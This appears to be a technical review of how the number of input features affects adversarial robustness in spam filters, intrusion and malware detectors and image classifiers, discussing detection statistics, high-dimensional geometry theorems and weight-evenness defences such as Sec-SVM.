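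Bao and colleagues' results and claims are also limited to linear models. In a neural network, the gradient varies from input to input, and removing features may change the shape of the boundary as well as its distance from the data.

### Are attacks on smaller models easier to detect?

Bao and colleagues argue that normalised distance better reflects the attacker's real difficulty, because a proportionally larger change should be easier to notice. To test this, they used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure how much attacked inputs differ statistically from clean ones. The MMD compares two samples using a similarity function called a kernel. It is large when inputs resemble others in their own sample more than they resemble inputs in the other sample.

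The MMD between attacked inputs and clean training inputs was 10 to 100 times the MMD between two clean samples at every number of features. Both MMDs grew as the number of features fell. The gap between them also widened, which led Bao and colleagues to conclude that attacks on smaller models are exponentially easier to detect.

That conclusion is doubtful because the ratio between the two figures stayed roughly constant. A detector's alarm threshold has to be above the variation among clean inputs, so if that variation grows as fast as the attack's effect, detection gets no easier.

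The choice of kernel may also explain part of the growth. Bao and colleagues used

K(x, z) = x·z ÷ (‖x‖₁‖z‖₁)

For two inputs whose features all have the same value, this statistic equals 1/d, where d is the number of features. It is 1/784 with all the pixels and 1/10 with ten of them, so its scale changes with the number of features even without an attack.

How well a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test detects attacks depends on the details of the test. Earlier studies had found that MMD tests failed to distinguish attacked data from clean data. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) replaced the standard kernel with one based on a neural network, tuned the test to maximise its chance of detecting a real difference, and allowed for attacked inputs that are not independent of one another. With these changes, the test detected the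 attacks.

Such tests also work on groups of inputs. *USAD* (2026), a paper on statistical detection of attacks, describes the task as comparing a set of queries with a clean reference sample. One altered file among thousands of ordinary ones may barely change the group's statistics.

### Which measure fits which threat

Total change is the better measure when each edit has a downside for the attacker. Each word a spammer disguises makes the message harder to read, regardless of how many other words are in the filter's vocabulary. In the example above, the 25-feature filter is easier to evade because evading it takes half as many edits, even though they are a larger share of its vocabulary. Counting changed features works less well for network flows, where sending one more packet can change several features at once.

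Relative change is more useful when the defender looks for unusual inputs, but d^(1/p) is not always the right divisor. Suppose the features are independent, standardised and normally distributed, and the defender checks each input's squared distance from the average. For clean inputs, the squared distance has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). A change of L2 size r, in a direction unrelated to the input, raises it by r² on average, or r²/√(2d) standard deviations.

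By this calculation, an L2 change of a given size stands out twice as much among 25 features as among 100. The comparable figure from Bao and colleagues' measure, the square of their normalised L2 distance, is four times as large. Their measure therefore correctly shows that the change stands out more among fewer features, but exaggerates the difference in this case. The calculation also assumes that the attacker ignores the detector. Bao and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Wagner in which attacks designed around particular detectors defeated most of them.

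A fixed budget per feature instead measures how badly a model could fail if every measurement were off by a small amount in the worst direction. Intrusion studies such as elShehaby and Matrawy's use this kind of budget, setting ε in standard deviations and applying it to every feature. An L∞ budget needs no rescaling, but it lets the attacker change each added feature without reducing how much the others can change. That is reasonable if the attacker can adjust all the features independently, but it gives the attacker too much freedom if the added features are fixed or tied to one another.

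### Attack success rates and unequal detectors

Many studies fix the budget and report the attack success rate (ASR) instead of a distance. The results can then depend on the budget. In the thesis, Bao chose average minimum distance because the trend across models of different size tended to vary with the budget.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends plotting the success rate against the budget, increasing the budget until the attack succeeds on every input. The plot shows whether the curves for two models cross. Summarising each curve by the area under it is a problem because the area under a curve of accuracy against budget depends on the model's accuracy before the attack, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a paper on robustness testing, points out.

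Differences in clean accuracy also distort the ASR. If it is calculated only over inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do, a weaker model's ASR excludes the inputs it already gets wrong, which are often the ones closest to the threshold. Suppose a wide detector catches all of 1,000 malicious flows, and an attack gets 100 borderline ones past it, for an ASR of 10%. A narrow detector misses those 100 flows even without the attack, and the attack gets 45 of the other 900 past it, for an ASR of 5%. The narrow detector has half the ASR but catches only 855 of the attacked flows, compared with 900 for the wide one. On the 900 flows that both detectors caught before the attack, the attack gets none past the wide detector and 5% past the narrow one. This is a reason to follow the guide's advice to compare models input by input.

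Removing features can lower clean performance. elShehaby and Matrawy's shallowest network had a clean recall of 94.65% with 12 features and 99.98% with 123. If an attack succeeded on 10% of the malicious flows that the 123-feature version caught, the 12-feature version would need an attack success rate below 4.9% to catch more attacked flows.

The gaps can be much larger among image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the clean accuracy of robust and ordinary classifiers. The robust models it lists for ImageNet photographs have clean accuracies from 50% to 84%, while its ordinary reference model reached 93.58%.

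The detectors being compared should also have the same false-alarm rate. A designer can make any detector harder to evade by lowering its alarm threshold, but it will then flag more benign inputs. Lowering the 25-feature detector's threshold by 1 would raise the example input's margin from 1 to 2. The smallest successful L1 change would then rise from 5 to 10, the same as for the 100-feature detector, with no change to the features or weights. A detector that flags everything has an ASR of zero. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing their filters at the threshold where each flags 1% of legitimate mail. Biggio, Fumera and Roli instead average the detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%.

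## What high-dimensional geometry proves and what image data show

The √d argument applies only to models with particular weights, but several papers from 2018 argued that no model can avoid adversarial examples, however it is trained, because in spaces with many dimensions almost every input lies close to a mistake or to another class. Their proofs use concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. They also assume that inputs spread widely over the space, which seems to be false for photographs.

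### Concentration of measure

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 100 times. The number of heads averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so more than 99% of sequences have at most 65 heads. About half of all sequences have 50 heads or fewer, and changing at most 15 tosses brings almost any sequence into that half. With 10,000 tosses, the standard deviation is 50, and 150 changes are enough. That is ten times as many changes, but only 1.5% of the tosses instead of 15%.

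Concentration of measure means that if a set fills half of a high-dimensional space, nearly all points in the space lie close to the set relative to the size of the space, however irregular the set's shape.

The same thing happens on the surface of a ball of radius 1. A random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.032 in 1,000 dimensions. About 99.9% of the surface therefore lies in the southern half or within 0.1 of it, compared with 55% in three dimensions. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shape has the smallest surroundings for its size, shows that for any other set covering half the surface, at least as much of the surface lies in the set or within 0.1 of it.

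### From a few errors to errors nearby

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, applied this property to a classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong. If more than half of all inputs were far from every error, then that 1% would all be far from more than half of the inputs. Concentration allows fewer points than that to be so far away, so at least half of the inputs must lie fairly close to an error. Applying the property again to that half shows that nearly all inputs lie fairly close to an error.

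When a classifier's d features are independent, the number an attacker needs to change grows only in proportion to √d. The constant multiplying √d matters when there are few features. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives an explicit bound for features spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of inputs more than k features away from an error is at most exp(−k²/d) divided by the error rate. With an error rate of 1%, this bound falls to 1% when k is about 3√d, which is 304 of 10,000 features, 34 of 123, or 11 of 12. The theorem therefore guarantees success against a 12-feature detector only if the attacker can change almost every feature.

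In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on the artificial task of telling apart points on two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. An attack that could only move points along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually stopped finding errors.

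Gilmer and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error. For a model that gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 2.33/√500, or 0.10. Their trained networks came close to this limit at every measurable error rate. The limit does not apply to a model without errors, and one simple network learned a perfect boundary from unlimited training data.

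On handwritten digits, the geometry allows errors to lie much farther from the data than an ordinary network's errors do. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contained 1% of the digits but lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3, so its error rate alone does not explain its vulnerability.

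### Limits for classifiers without errors

Other proofs start from the regions into which a classifier divides the space, so they don't need to assume that it makes errors. If the region for one class fills at most half the space, nearly every point in that region is close to its edge. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) continues this work with untrained image networks.

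Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth generator produces each image from a list of random numbers called a latent vector. If moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, and no class contains more than half of the images, then a change of L2 size 2L can alter the label of more than 80% of images, for any classifier and any number of pixels. When L is 1 and images are on average as long as their latent vectors, this change is about a fifth of an image's length for 100 latent numbers and a fiftieth for 10,000.

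Real networks were far more fragile than this limit requires. For a generator with 100 latent dimensions trained on CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a change of 10% of an image's length as a vector would fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. A change of only 0.2% fooled an adversarially trained network, and about 0.02% fooled ordinary networks.

Shafahi and colleagues dropped the generator and considered inputs whose d features each lie between 0 and 1. They assumed that the probability density of a class never exceeds some value U. This value is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole space, and at least 1/V for a class confined to a volume V. If the classifier assigns at most half the space to the class, then a random input from the class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of another label, with probability at least

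1 − U · exp(−πε²) ÷ (2πε)

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues traced to a misprint because the proof gives π. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3% for any number of features. With 3,072 features, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 change of 1 is less than 2% of the longest distance between two points in the space.

Under a fixed L2 budget, the bound is the same for 10 features as for 10,000. It becomes stronger with the number of features, d, only if the budget grows as √d to keep the change per feature constant.

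The theorem implies very little about L∞ attacks on such inputs. For example, a classifier's output might depend only on whether the first feature exceeds 0.5. If inputs are spread evenly, the average change needed to fool this classifier is 0.25 in both L2 and L∞, however many other features there are.

### Classes that occupy very little space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) observed in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that people recognise images reliably despite small changes. No classifier, including human vision, could do this if the impossibility theorems applied to natural images. They concluded that natural images must violate the theorems' assumptions and worked out how.

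A classifier resists L2 changes of size ε only on points that lie at least ε inside the region for their class. In many dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. Shrinking the radius of a ball from 1 to 0.9 leaves 35% of its volume in 10 dimensions, but less than 0.003% in 100. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can therefore exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its inputs in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the classes are equally common, every class must meet this condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such classes localised, to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

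A robust classifier exists if nearly all of each class lies in its own region and the regions are more than 2ε apart. This classifier assigns a class's label to every point within ε of that class's region. Localisation alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. The proof does not provide a general way to find the robust classifier from training data.

Pal and colleagues give an example on the surface of a sphere. The points of one class have distances from a pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere. A flat cut can separate the classes, and a change of 0.01 then alters the label of only about 10% of the first class in any number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because the density of the first class has no upper limit near the pole.

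### How much space real image classes fill

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for localisation on their pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes. For each class, they found the smallest box that contained all its pictures and had sides aligned to the principal components, the directions in which the pictures vary most and least. They calculated λ = −ln(volume) ÷ d, so the box's volume is e^(−λd). If λ stays above some fixed positive number as d grows, the volume shrinks at least exponentially.

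A box has zero volume if there are fewer pictures than dimensions. To avoid this, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used small pictures and made at least 30,000 versions per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. The table shows the average λ over the classes in each dataset.

| Pictures | 32 pixels a side | 64 pixels | 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds (VegSeed) | 0.80 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
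| Food (Food-30) | 0.82 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| AI-generated (ResynthDB) | 1.28 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For the seeds, a typical side of the box shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The classes also became smaller relative to the box around the whole dataset, whose λ rose from 0.43 to 2.31.

The increase is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the number of pictures per dimension fell from about ten at 32 pixels a side to just over one at 96, which makes the narrowest sides of the box look narrower than they are. The seed classes also started from only 300 photographs each. Even so, the lowest values are high enough to make Shafahi and colleagues' bound useless here. With a density of at least e^(λd), the bound rises above zero in high dimensions only if the mean squared change per pixel exceeds about λ/π. For λ = 0.80, this means changing every pixel by half its full range, whereas real attacks on these pictures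 needed mean squared changes of about 0.0001 or less in most cases.

Given these measurements, the theoretical proof that these networks must be vulnerable no longer applies, but this doesn't show that robust ones exist. Showing that would also require the classes to be well separated, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe as generally intractable to check for real images.

### The attacks on 192 networks

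Even without that proof, smaller changes per pixel fooled the 192 networks as the pictures got larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used three standard image networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50) and CLIP+MLP, a small classifier on top of the pretrained image encoder CLIP. They trained each model in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, on JPEG-compressed pictures, and on denoised pictures. The figures below are again the mean squared changes per pixel that fooled a network on 90% of the pictures.

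On the food and AI-generated pictures, the change needed fell with each increase in size, with two exceptions, both on the AI-generated pictures. For MobileNet with JPEG compression, it rose slightly from 64 to 128 pixels a side before falling about 29-fold at 256. For ordinary MobileNet, it stayed level from 256 to 400.

An image 400 pixels a side has 39 times as many pixels as one 64 pixels a side, so the total L2 change is smaller in the larger image only if the mean squared change per pixel falls by more than a factor of 39.

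| Pictures | Network | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Fall | Total L2 change at 400, relative to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Ordinary CLIP+MLP | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 10-fold | 2.0 times |
| Seeds | Most robust at each size | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold | 1.6 times |
| Food | Ordinary CLIP+MLP | 3.99 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.12 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5-fold | 2.4 times |
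| AI-generated | Ordinary CLIP+MLP | 1.29 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.94 × 10⁻⁸ | 26-fold | 1.2 times |
| AI-generated | MobileNet, adversarial training | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.08 × 10⁻⁷ | 342-fold | 0.3 times |

On the food pictures, fooling each of the 16 combinations of network and training took a larger total change at 400 pixels than at 64. On the AI-generated pictures, seven of the 16, all versions of MobileNet or ResNet-50, took a smaller total change at 400 pixels. For these seven, larger pictures made attacks easier by either measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that size may matter more when a classifier relies on weak clues, as in identifying which generator made a picture.

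The CLIP+MLP results are harder to interpret because the model first resizes every picture to 224 pixels a side. The L2 figures in the table are based on the assumption that the attack changed the picture before this step. If so, the encoder always had the same number of inputs, and something else must explain the trend. One possible cause is that enlarging a small picture blurs the attacker's changes, which rules out the finest patterns.

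For CLIP+MLP on the largest seed pictures, the typical change per pixel was only about a tenth of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file could erase much of the change.

### Forcing a particular label

The attacks above succeed if the network gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. For example, an attacker trying to evade a detector that distinguishes several kinds of malicious traffic needs the benign label, because changing one malicious label to another gains little.

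Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended Shafahi and colleagues' theorem to targeted attacks. If the classifier assigns at least a fixed share V₀ of the space to every class, reaching a chosen class takes an extra L2 distance of about √(ln(1/V₀)/π). With ten equal regions, this distance is about 0.86 in any number of dimensions, so it becomes negligible relative to the total budget if that budget grows as √d. Like the original, the extended theorem requires a bounded density, which the images don't appear to have.

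In the experiments with images 64 pixels a side, a targeted attack on the most robust seed classifiers needed on average 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one. At 400 pixels, the ratio was 2.3. On the food pictures, it fell from 3.6 to 2.6. On the AI-generated pictures, it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels, then rose to 3.9 at 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the rise to numerical fluctuations, since the changes were tiny at that size. For the hardest target class, the ratio on the AI-generated pictures was about 6.5 at both the smallest and the largest size. The expected decline is therefore clear in only two of the three datasets.

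### When images become too small

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) found in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* that shrinking the input can also make a network less robust. They resized handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and CIFAR-10 images to a range of sizes, trained networks on each size, and measured the share of correctly classified images that the networks still got right under four attacks, including FGSM and PGD.

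Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but it was also worse at very small sizes under every attack except Carlini and Wagner's. Sun and colleagues suggested that networks overfit when they have too few inputs, and noted that accuracy on clean images fell as well. Shrinking an image also removes details that separate the classes, which could leave more images close to the decision boundary. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used images at least 64 pixels a side in their main experiments, which may have been too large to show this effect.

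### Extra pixels and extra features

Increasing an image's resolution is an imperfect model for adding features, because neighbouring pixels are usually almost the same. Shafahi and colleagues showed the effect of this redundancy by replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of b × b copies. They proved that the best possible robustness, measured as a total L2 change, grows exactly b-fold. The L2 length of the images grows by the same factor, so the enlarged digits are fundamentally no easier or harder to attack. Ordinary training still produced more fragile networks on the larger digits, as in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiment, but the robustness of adversarially trained networks closely matched the theorem's scaling.

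Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. Both tasks have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers concluded that the complexity of the images mattered more than the number of inputs.

One measure of that complexity is the data's intrinsic dimension, which differs from its ambient dimension, the number of inputs. Haldar and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of handwritten digits at 13 to 38, depending on the method, while the ambient dimension is 784. For CIFAR-10, the estimates ranged from 9 to 32, while the ambient dimension is 3,072. Copying pixels raises only the ambient dimension, so it widens the gap that their theory links to vulnerability.

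Vulnerability can also increase with the intrinsic dimension itself. *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) studies classifiers that give an input the label of its nearest neighbour in the training data. It proves that, as the local intrinsic dimension rises, less noise is needed on average to make a more distant neighbour the nearest. *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to search systems that rank items by similarity.

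The reason is that the number of points within a distance r grows roughly as r^ℓ, where ℓ is the local intrinsic dimension. If ℓ is 2, the nearest neighbour is typically about a tenth as far away as the hundredth, so an attacker has to cover roughly 90% of the distance to the hundredth neighbour to make it the nearest. If ℓ is 20, the nearest neighbour is typically about 79% as far away as the hundredth, so the attacker has to cover only about 21% of that distance.

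A new feature in a table may raise only the ambient dimension, or both the ambient and intrinsic dimensions. Suppose a detector already uses a flow's duration and packet count. Adding packets per second, like adding a copied pixel, raises the ambient dimension by one but leaves the intrinsic dimension unchanged, because the other two features determine its value. Adding an independent measurement, such as the age of the domain name that the flow contacts, can raise both.

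An independent feature may also move the classes further apart. Suppose malicious flows average one standard deviation higher than benign ones on each of k independent features, and a linear detector weights the features equally. An average malicious flow reaches the midpoint between the classes when every feature falls by half a standard deviation. The L∞ change needed is therefore the same for any k, while the L2 change needed rises from 1.6 standard deviations for 10 features to 5 for 100. Enlarging a photograph rarely adds this much new information, so the image experiments are better evidence about redundant features than about informative ones.

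## Why a model with few features can be easier to fool

Removing features can make a classifier easier to fool because its decision depends more on each feature that remains. The classifier also has less evidence to average, so more malicious inputs score close to the threshold, where a small change is enough to move them across it.

### Concentrated weights

Globerson and Roweis argued in 2006 that a classifier should not put too much weight on any single feature, because that feature may behave differently after training or the sensor that measures it may fail. An attacker makes this problem worse by choosing which feature changes. In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) proposed heuristics for spreading a linear classifier's weights more evenly.

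The usual measure of the result is weight evenness. Sort the absolute weights from largest to smallest, and let F_k be the share of the total that belongs to the k largest. Zhang and colleagues give the formula as

E = 2 ÷ (d − 1) × [d − (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_d)]

E is 0 when one feature has all the weight and 1 when all the weights are equal. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler measure, ‖w‖₁ ÷ (d‖w‖_∞), which is the average absolute weight divided by the largest. It runs from 1/d to 1.

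The table applies both measures to three made-up spam filters in which each feature records whether a word is present. The absolute weights in each filter add up to 10, and a spam message scores 3.5. The attacker can lower the score by the full weight of any word they add or remove.

| Filter | Absolute weights | E | ‖w‖₁ ÷ (d‖w‖_∞) | Words to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten words, even | ten of 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
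| Ten words, uneven | 4, 2 and eight of 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Two words, even | 5 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two ten-word filters have the same number of features, but one is four times as hard to evade. The two-word filter is perfectly even, yet a single word is enough to evade it. Evenness measures a filter only against the best possible result for its number of features, so it is a poor guide for comparing filters with different numbers of features.

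This attacker's success depends mainly on the size of the largest weight relative to the margin. If the weights add up to 10, the largest of d weights must be at least 10/d, so a filter with few features has to rely heavily on some of them. With many features, every weight can be small, but ordinary training may not keep them small.

### Changing a few features a lot, or many a little

Spreading the weights evenly does not help against every attacker. If the ten features were continuous measurements, an attacker who moved each by 0.1 would lower the score by 1 in both ten-feature filters, because their weights have the same L1 norm.

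Demontis and Russu work out which pattern of weights works best against each kind of attacker. They build on a result about support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers trained to leave a wide gap between the classes. Under mild conditions, training an SVM to withstand worst-case changes to its training data is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. The right penalty is the norm dual to the one that limits the changes.

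| What limits the attacker | Typical attack | Best penalty | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change (L1) | a few features, a lot | largest weight (L∞) | nearly equal sizes |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | many features, moderately | L2, as in a standard SVM | few exact zeros |
| Largest single change (L∞) | every feature, a little | L1 | many exact zeros |

Training against the attacker in the last row therefore tends to produce a model that uses few features, while training against the attacker in the first row produces one that uses nearly all of them. This partly explains the disagreement about width. For example, in Bao and colleagues' experiments, the L1 penalty made models harder to fool as measured by L∞ distance but, on handwritten digits, easier to fool as measured by raw L1 distance.

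Demontis and colleagues tested five penalties against attackers who knew the model completely. The tasks included filtering spam using 200 words and detecting malicious PDF files from 114 keyword counts. In each of five repetitions, they trained on 500 examples and attacked the malicious half of another 500. The SVM with the L∞ penalty lost performance most slowly as the attacker changed more words or keywords.

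Demontis and colleagues also proposed a compromise for devices with little memory, a penalty of (1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖_∞, where ρ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between removing features and evening out the weights of the rest. The resulting SVM had many more zero weights than the L∞ version and was reasonably robust to attacks on a few features. On the PDF files, it was more robust than the standard SVM even though its weights were less even. They explain that their attacker could only add keywords, while the evenness measure also counts weights that an attacker could exploit only by removing keywords.

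When an attacker altered a handwritten 9 so that the classifier would read it as an 8, the ranking depended on the attack. The L∞ and combined penalties did better when the attacker changed a few pixels heavily. The standard SVM and the SVM with combined L1 and L2 penalties did better when the attacker blurred the whole image slightly.

### Even weights in an Android malware detector

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) tested even weights on a larger scale. It used Drebin, a linear SVM that classifies Android apps without running them. Drebin's features record whether an app requests certain permissions, calls certain system functions or contains certain network addresses. The data contained 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, with over a million features across them. The researchers kept only the 10,000 features that best separated the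 classes, which made little difference to Drebin's accuracy.

Their modified detector, Sec-SVM, puts an upper and a lower bound on every weight. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the standard SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so the maximum drop in score from a single change was a fifth as large. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, an attacker with full knowledge of the model could reduce the standard SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing two features, but had to change 15 to do the same to Sec-SVM. On unaltered apps, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the standard SVM.

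Both detectors had 10,000 features available, so the difference in robustness came from the weights. Demontis and colleagues conclude that security conflicts with sparsity, because a secure linear model relies on "many, possibly redundant, features". Redundant features help because they support the same classification, so an attacker has to change all of them.

This protection fails if the attacker can make enough changes. In the same study, malware that closely imitated benign apps had almost the same feature values as they did, and no choice of weights can separate identical inputs. *Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) finds a sharp limit in one idealised example with d features, where the best classifier has an error rate of about 16% without an attack. If the number of features the attacker can change grows more slowly than √d, a suitable classifier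 can keep the error at about 16% as d goes to infinity. If it grows faster than √d, no classifier does better than one that ignores the input. For 10,000 features √d is 100, while for 12 features it is about 3.5. The paper also gives an example without a sharp limit, in which the error rises gradually with the number of changes.

A nonlinear model has no single set of weights, but how evenly its individual decisions depend on the features can still indicate how robust it is. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, measured this evenness for five kinds of classifier, including a nonlinear SVM, on two collections of apps. The attacker could add features to an app but not remove them. Classifiers whose decisions depended more evenly on the features were more robust. The relationship was strong when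 evenness was measured with either of two explanation methods, one of which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value and so counts only features the app has. The gradient alone was not a reliable guide to robustness.

### Thin margins

Having few features also makes a classifier's scores less reliable, regardless of how the weights are distributed. Each feature is a noisy clue, and the noise partly cancels when a classifier adds up many independent clues. With fewer clues, the scores of malicious and benign inputs overlap more. The classifier therefore misclassifies more inputs even before an attack, and a small change is enough to flip its decision on more of the rest.

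A hypothetical detector shows how this interacts with the attacker's ability to change every feature. The figures are calculated for illustration and don't come from an experiment. Within each class, the features are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. Feature i averages +μᵢ for malicious inputs and −μᵢ for benign ones, and the two classes are equally common. The detector's threshold is zero, and it weights each feature by μᵢ, which gives the lowest error on unaltered inputs. The first 30 features are fairly informative (μ = 0.3), and the next 93 are weak (μ = 0.05).

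The score of a malicious input then averages Σμ², with a standard deviation of √(Σμ²). An attacker who shifts every feature by ε towards the benign side lowers the score by εΣμ. The share of malicious inputs that the detector misses is

error = Φ(−(Σμ² − εΣμ) ÷ √(Σμ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 12 features, for example, the average margin is 12 × 0.3² = 1.08, and the standard deviation is 1.04. An attack with ε = 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 × 12 × 0.3 = 0.36. The remaining 0.72 is 0.69 standard deviations, so the detector misses 24.4% of malicious inputs. The table also gives the error on benign inputs if someone shifts them the opposite way.

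| Features | Average margin | Margin in standard deviations | Clean error | Error at ε = 0.1 | Error at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 14.9% | 24.4% | 75.6% |
| 30 | 2.70 | 1.64 | 5.0% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| 123 | 2.93 | 1.71 | 4.3% | 18.0% | 98.8% |

The detector with the most features has the lowest error rate on unaltered inputs. Under the small attack, the 30-feature detector, the middle one in size, does best. Under the large attack, the detector with the fewest features does best, although all three would be wrong more than half the time.

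Each added feature raises the average margin by μ² and the attack's effect by εμ. Going from 12 to 30 features raises the margin by 1.62 and the small attack's effect by only 0.54. Adding the 93 weak features raises the margin by 0.23 and the same attack's effect by 0.47. A feature therefore helps if its signal μ is well above ε, and tends to hurt if μ is below ε. To help, a feature needs a μ somewhat above ε because it also adds noise. At ε = 0.1, a 31st feature would need a μ of at least 0.15 to lower the 30-feature detector's error.

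The best number of features thus depends on the attacker's budget as well as on the features themselves. The example also favors long feature lists, because none of its features is redundant.

The small attack shows the same pattern in success rate as in error. It succeeds on 11% of the malicious inputs that the detector caught before the attack with 12 features, 9% with 30 and 14% with 123. elShehaby and Matrawy found a similar dip between 12 and 30 features in some of their intrusion detectors, and attributed it to the heavy weights of the 12 features. Thin margins may be a better explanation. The attacks in their study could move every feature by up to ε, and concentrating the same total weight on fewer features does not make a linear score more sensitive to such attacks.

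The result changes under two other attack budgets, where the 12-feature detector is the easiest to fool. If the attacker has a fixed L2 budget of 0.5, the error is 29.5% with 12 features, 12.6% with 30 and 11.3% with 123, so even the weak features help. If the attacker can alter only one of the stronger features, they have to move it by 3.6 standard deviations to bring an average malicious input to the threshold of the 12-feature detector, compared with 9.0 for 30 features and 9.8 for 123.

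### Keeping weak features but ignoring them

The 93 weak features do harm at ε = 0.1 only if the detector gives them weight. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the linear classifier with the lowest error under L∞ attacks for two classes with normally distributed features. This classifier uses soft-thresholding, which reduces the absolute value of each feature's mean by ε before using the mean as a weight, and sets the weight to zero if that absolute value is smaller than ε.

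With ε = 0.1, the weights in the example become 0.2 for the 30 stronger features and zero for the others. The 123-feature detector then makes the same decisions as the 30-feature one. Its error under attack falls from 18.0% to 13.7%, while its clean error rises from 4.3% to 5.0%. With ε = 0.5, every weight becomes zero, and no linear classifier can do better than guessing.

A designer who trains for the right attack budget can therefore collect all 123 measurements without making the detector more vulnerable. In the example, deleting the weak features has the same effect as this training, but in general soft-thresholding also changes the balance among the remaining features. Both methods require the designer to know roughly how much the attacker can change each feature.

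Dobriban and colleagues found that, for L2 attacks, the classifier with the lowest clean error is also the most robust when the two classes are equally common. The most accurate and most robust classifiers differ when one class is more common than the other, as is usually the case with malicious and benign traffic.

### Early experiments on Android malware

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, were among the first to test feature reduction as a defence for malware detectors. They trained neural networks on the DREBIN dataset, which describes 129,013 Android apps with 545,333 yes-or-no features. Their attacker could add up to 20 features to a malicious app, but only in the manifest, the file that declares an app's components and permissions. Additions there do not interfere with what the app does. At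 each step, the attacker used the gradient to choose the addition that most increased the benign score.

Against a network with all the features, the attack got about 62% of previously detected malware past the detector. The researchers first reduced the list by simple rules, such as keeping only features found in several apps. Most of the reduced networks were easier to fool. A network that used only manifest features did worst, misclassifying up to 99% of the altered malware. It still had 233,727 features, so a shortage of features hardly explains the result. The rule had removed all the features taken from the app's code, which this attacker could not change, so the classification depended entirely on the manifest.

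They then ranked features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's value reveals about the label. The n below is the cutoff in this ranking.

| Features kept | Misclassification under attack |
|---|---|
| All | about 62% |
| Highest-ranked, n up to about 1,600 | at least 70% |
| Highest-ranked, n = 1,700 | about 60% |
| Lowest-ranked, very small n | over 90% |
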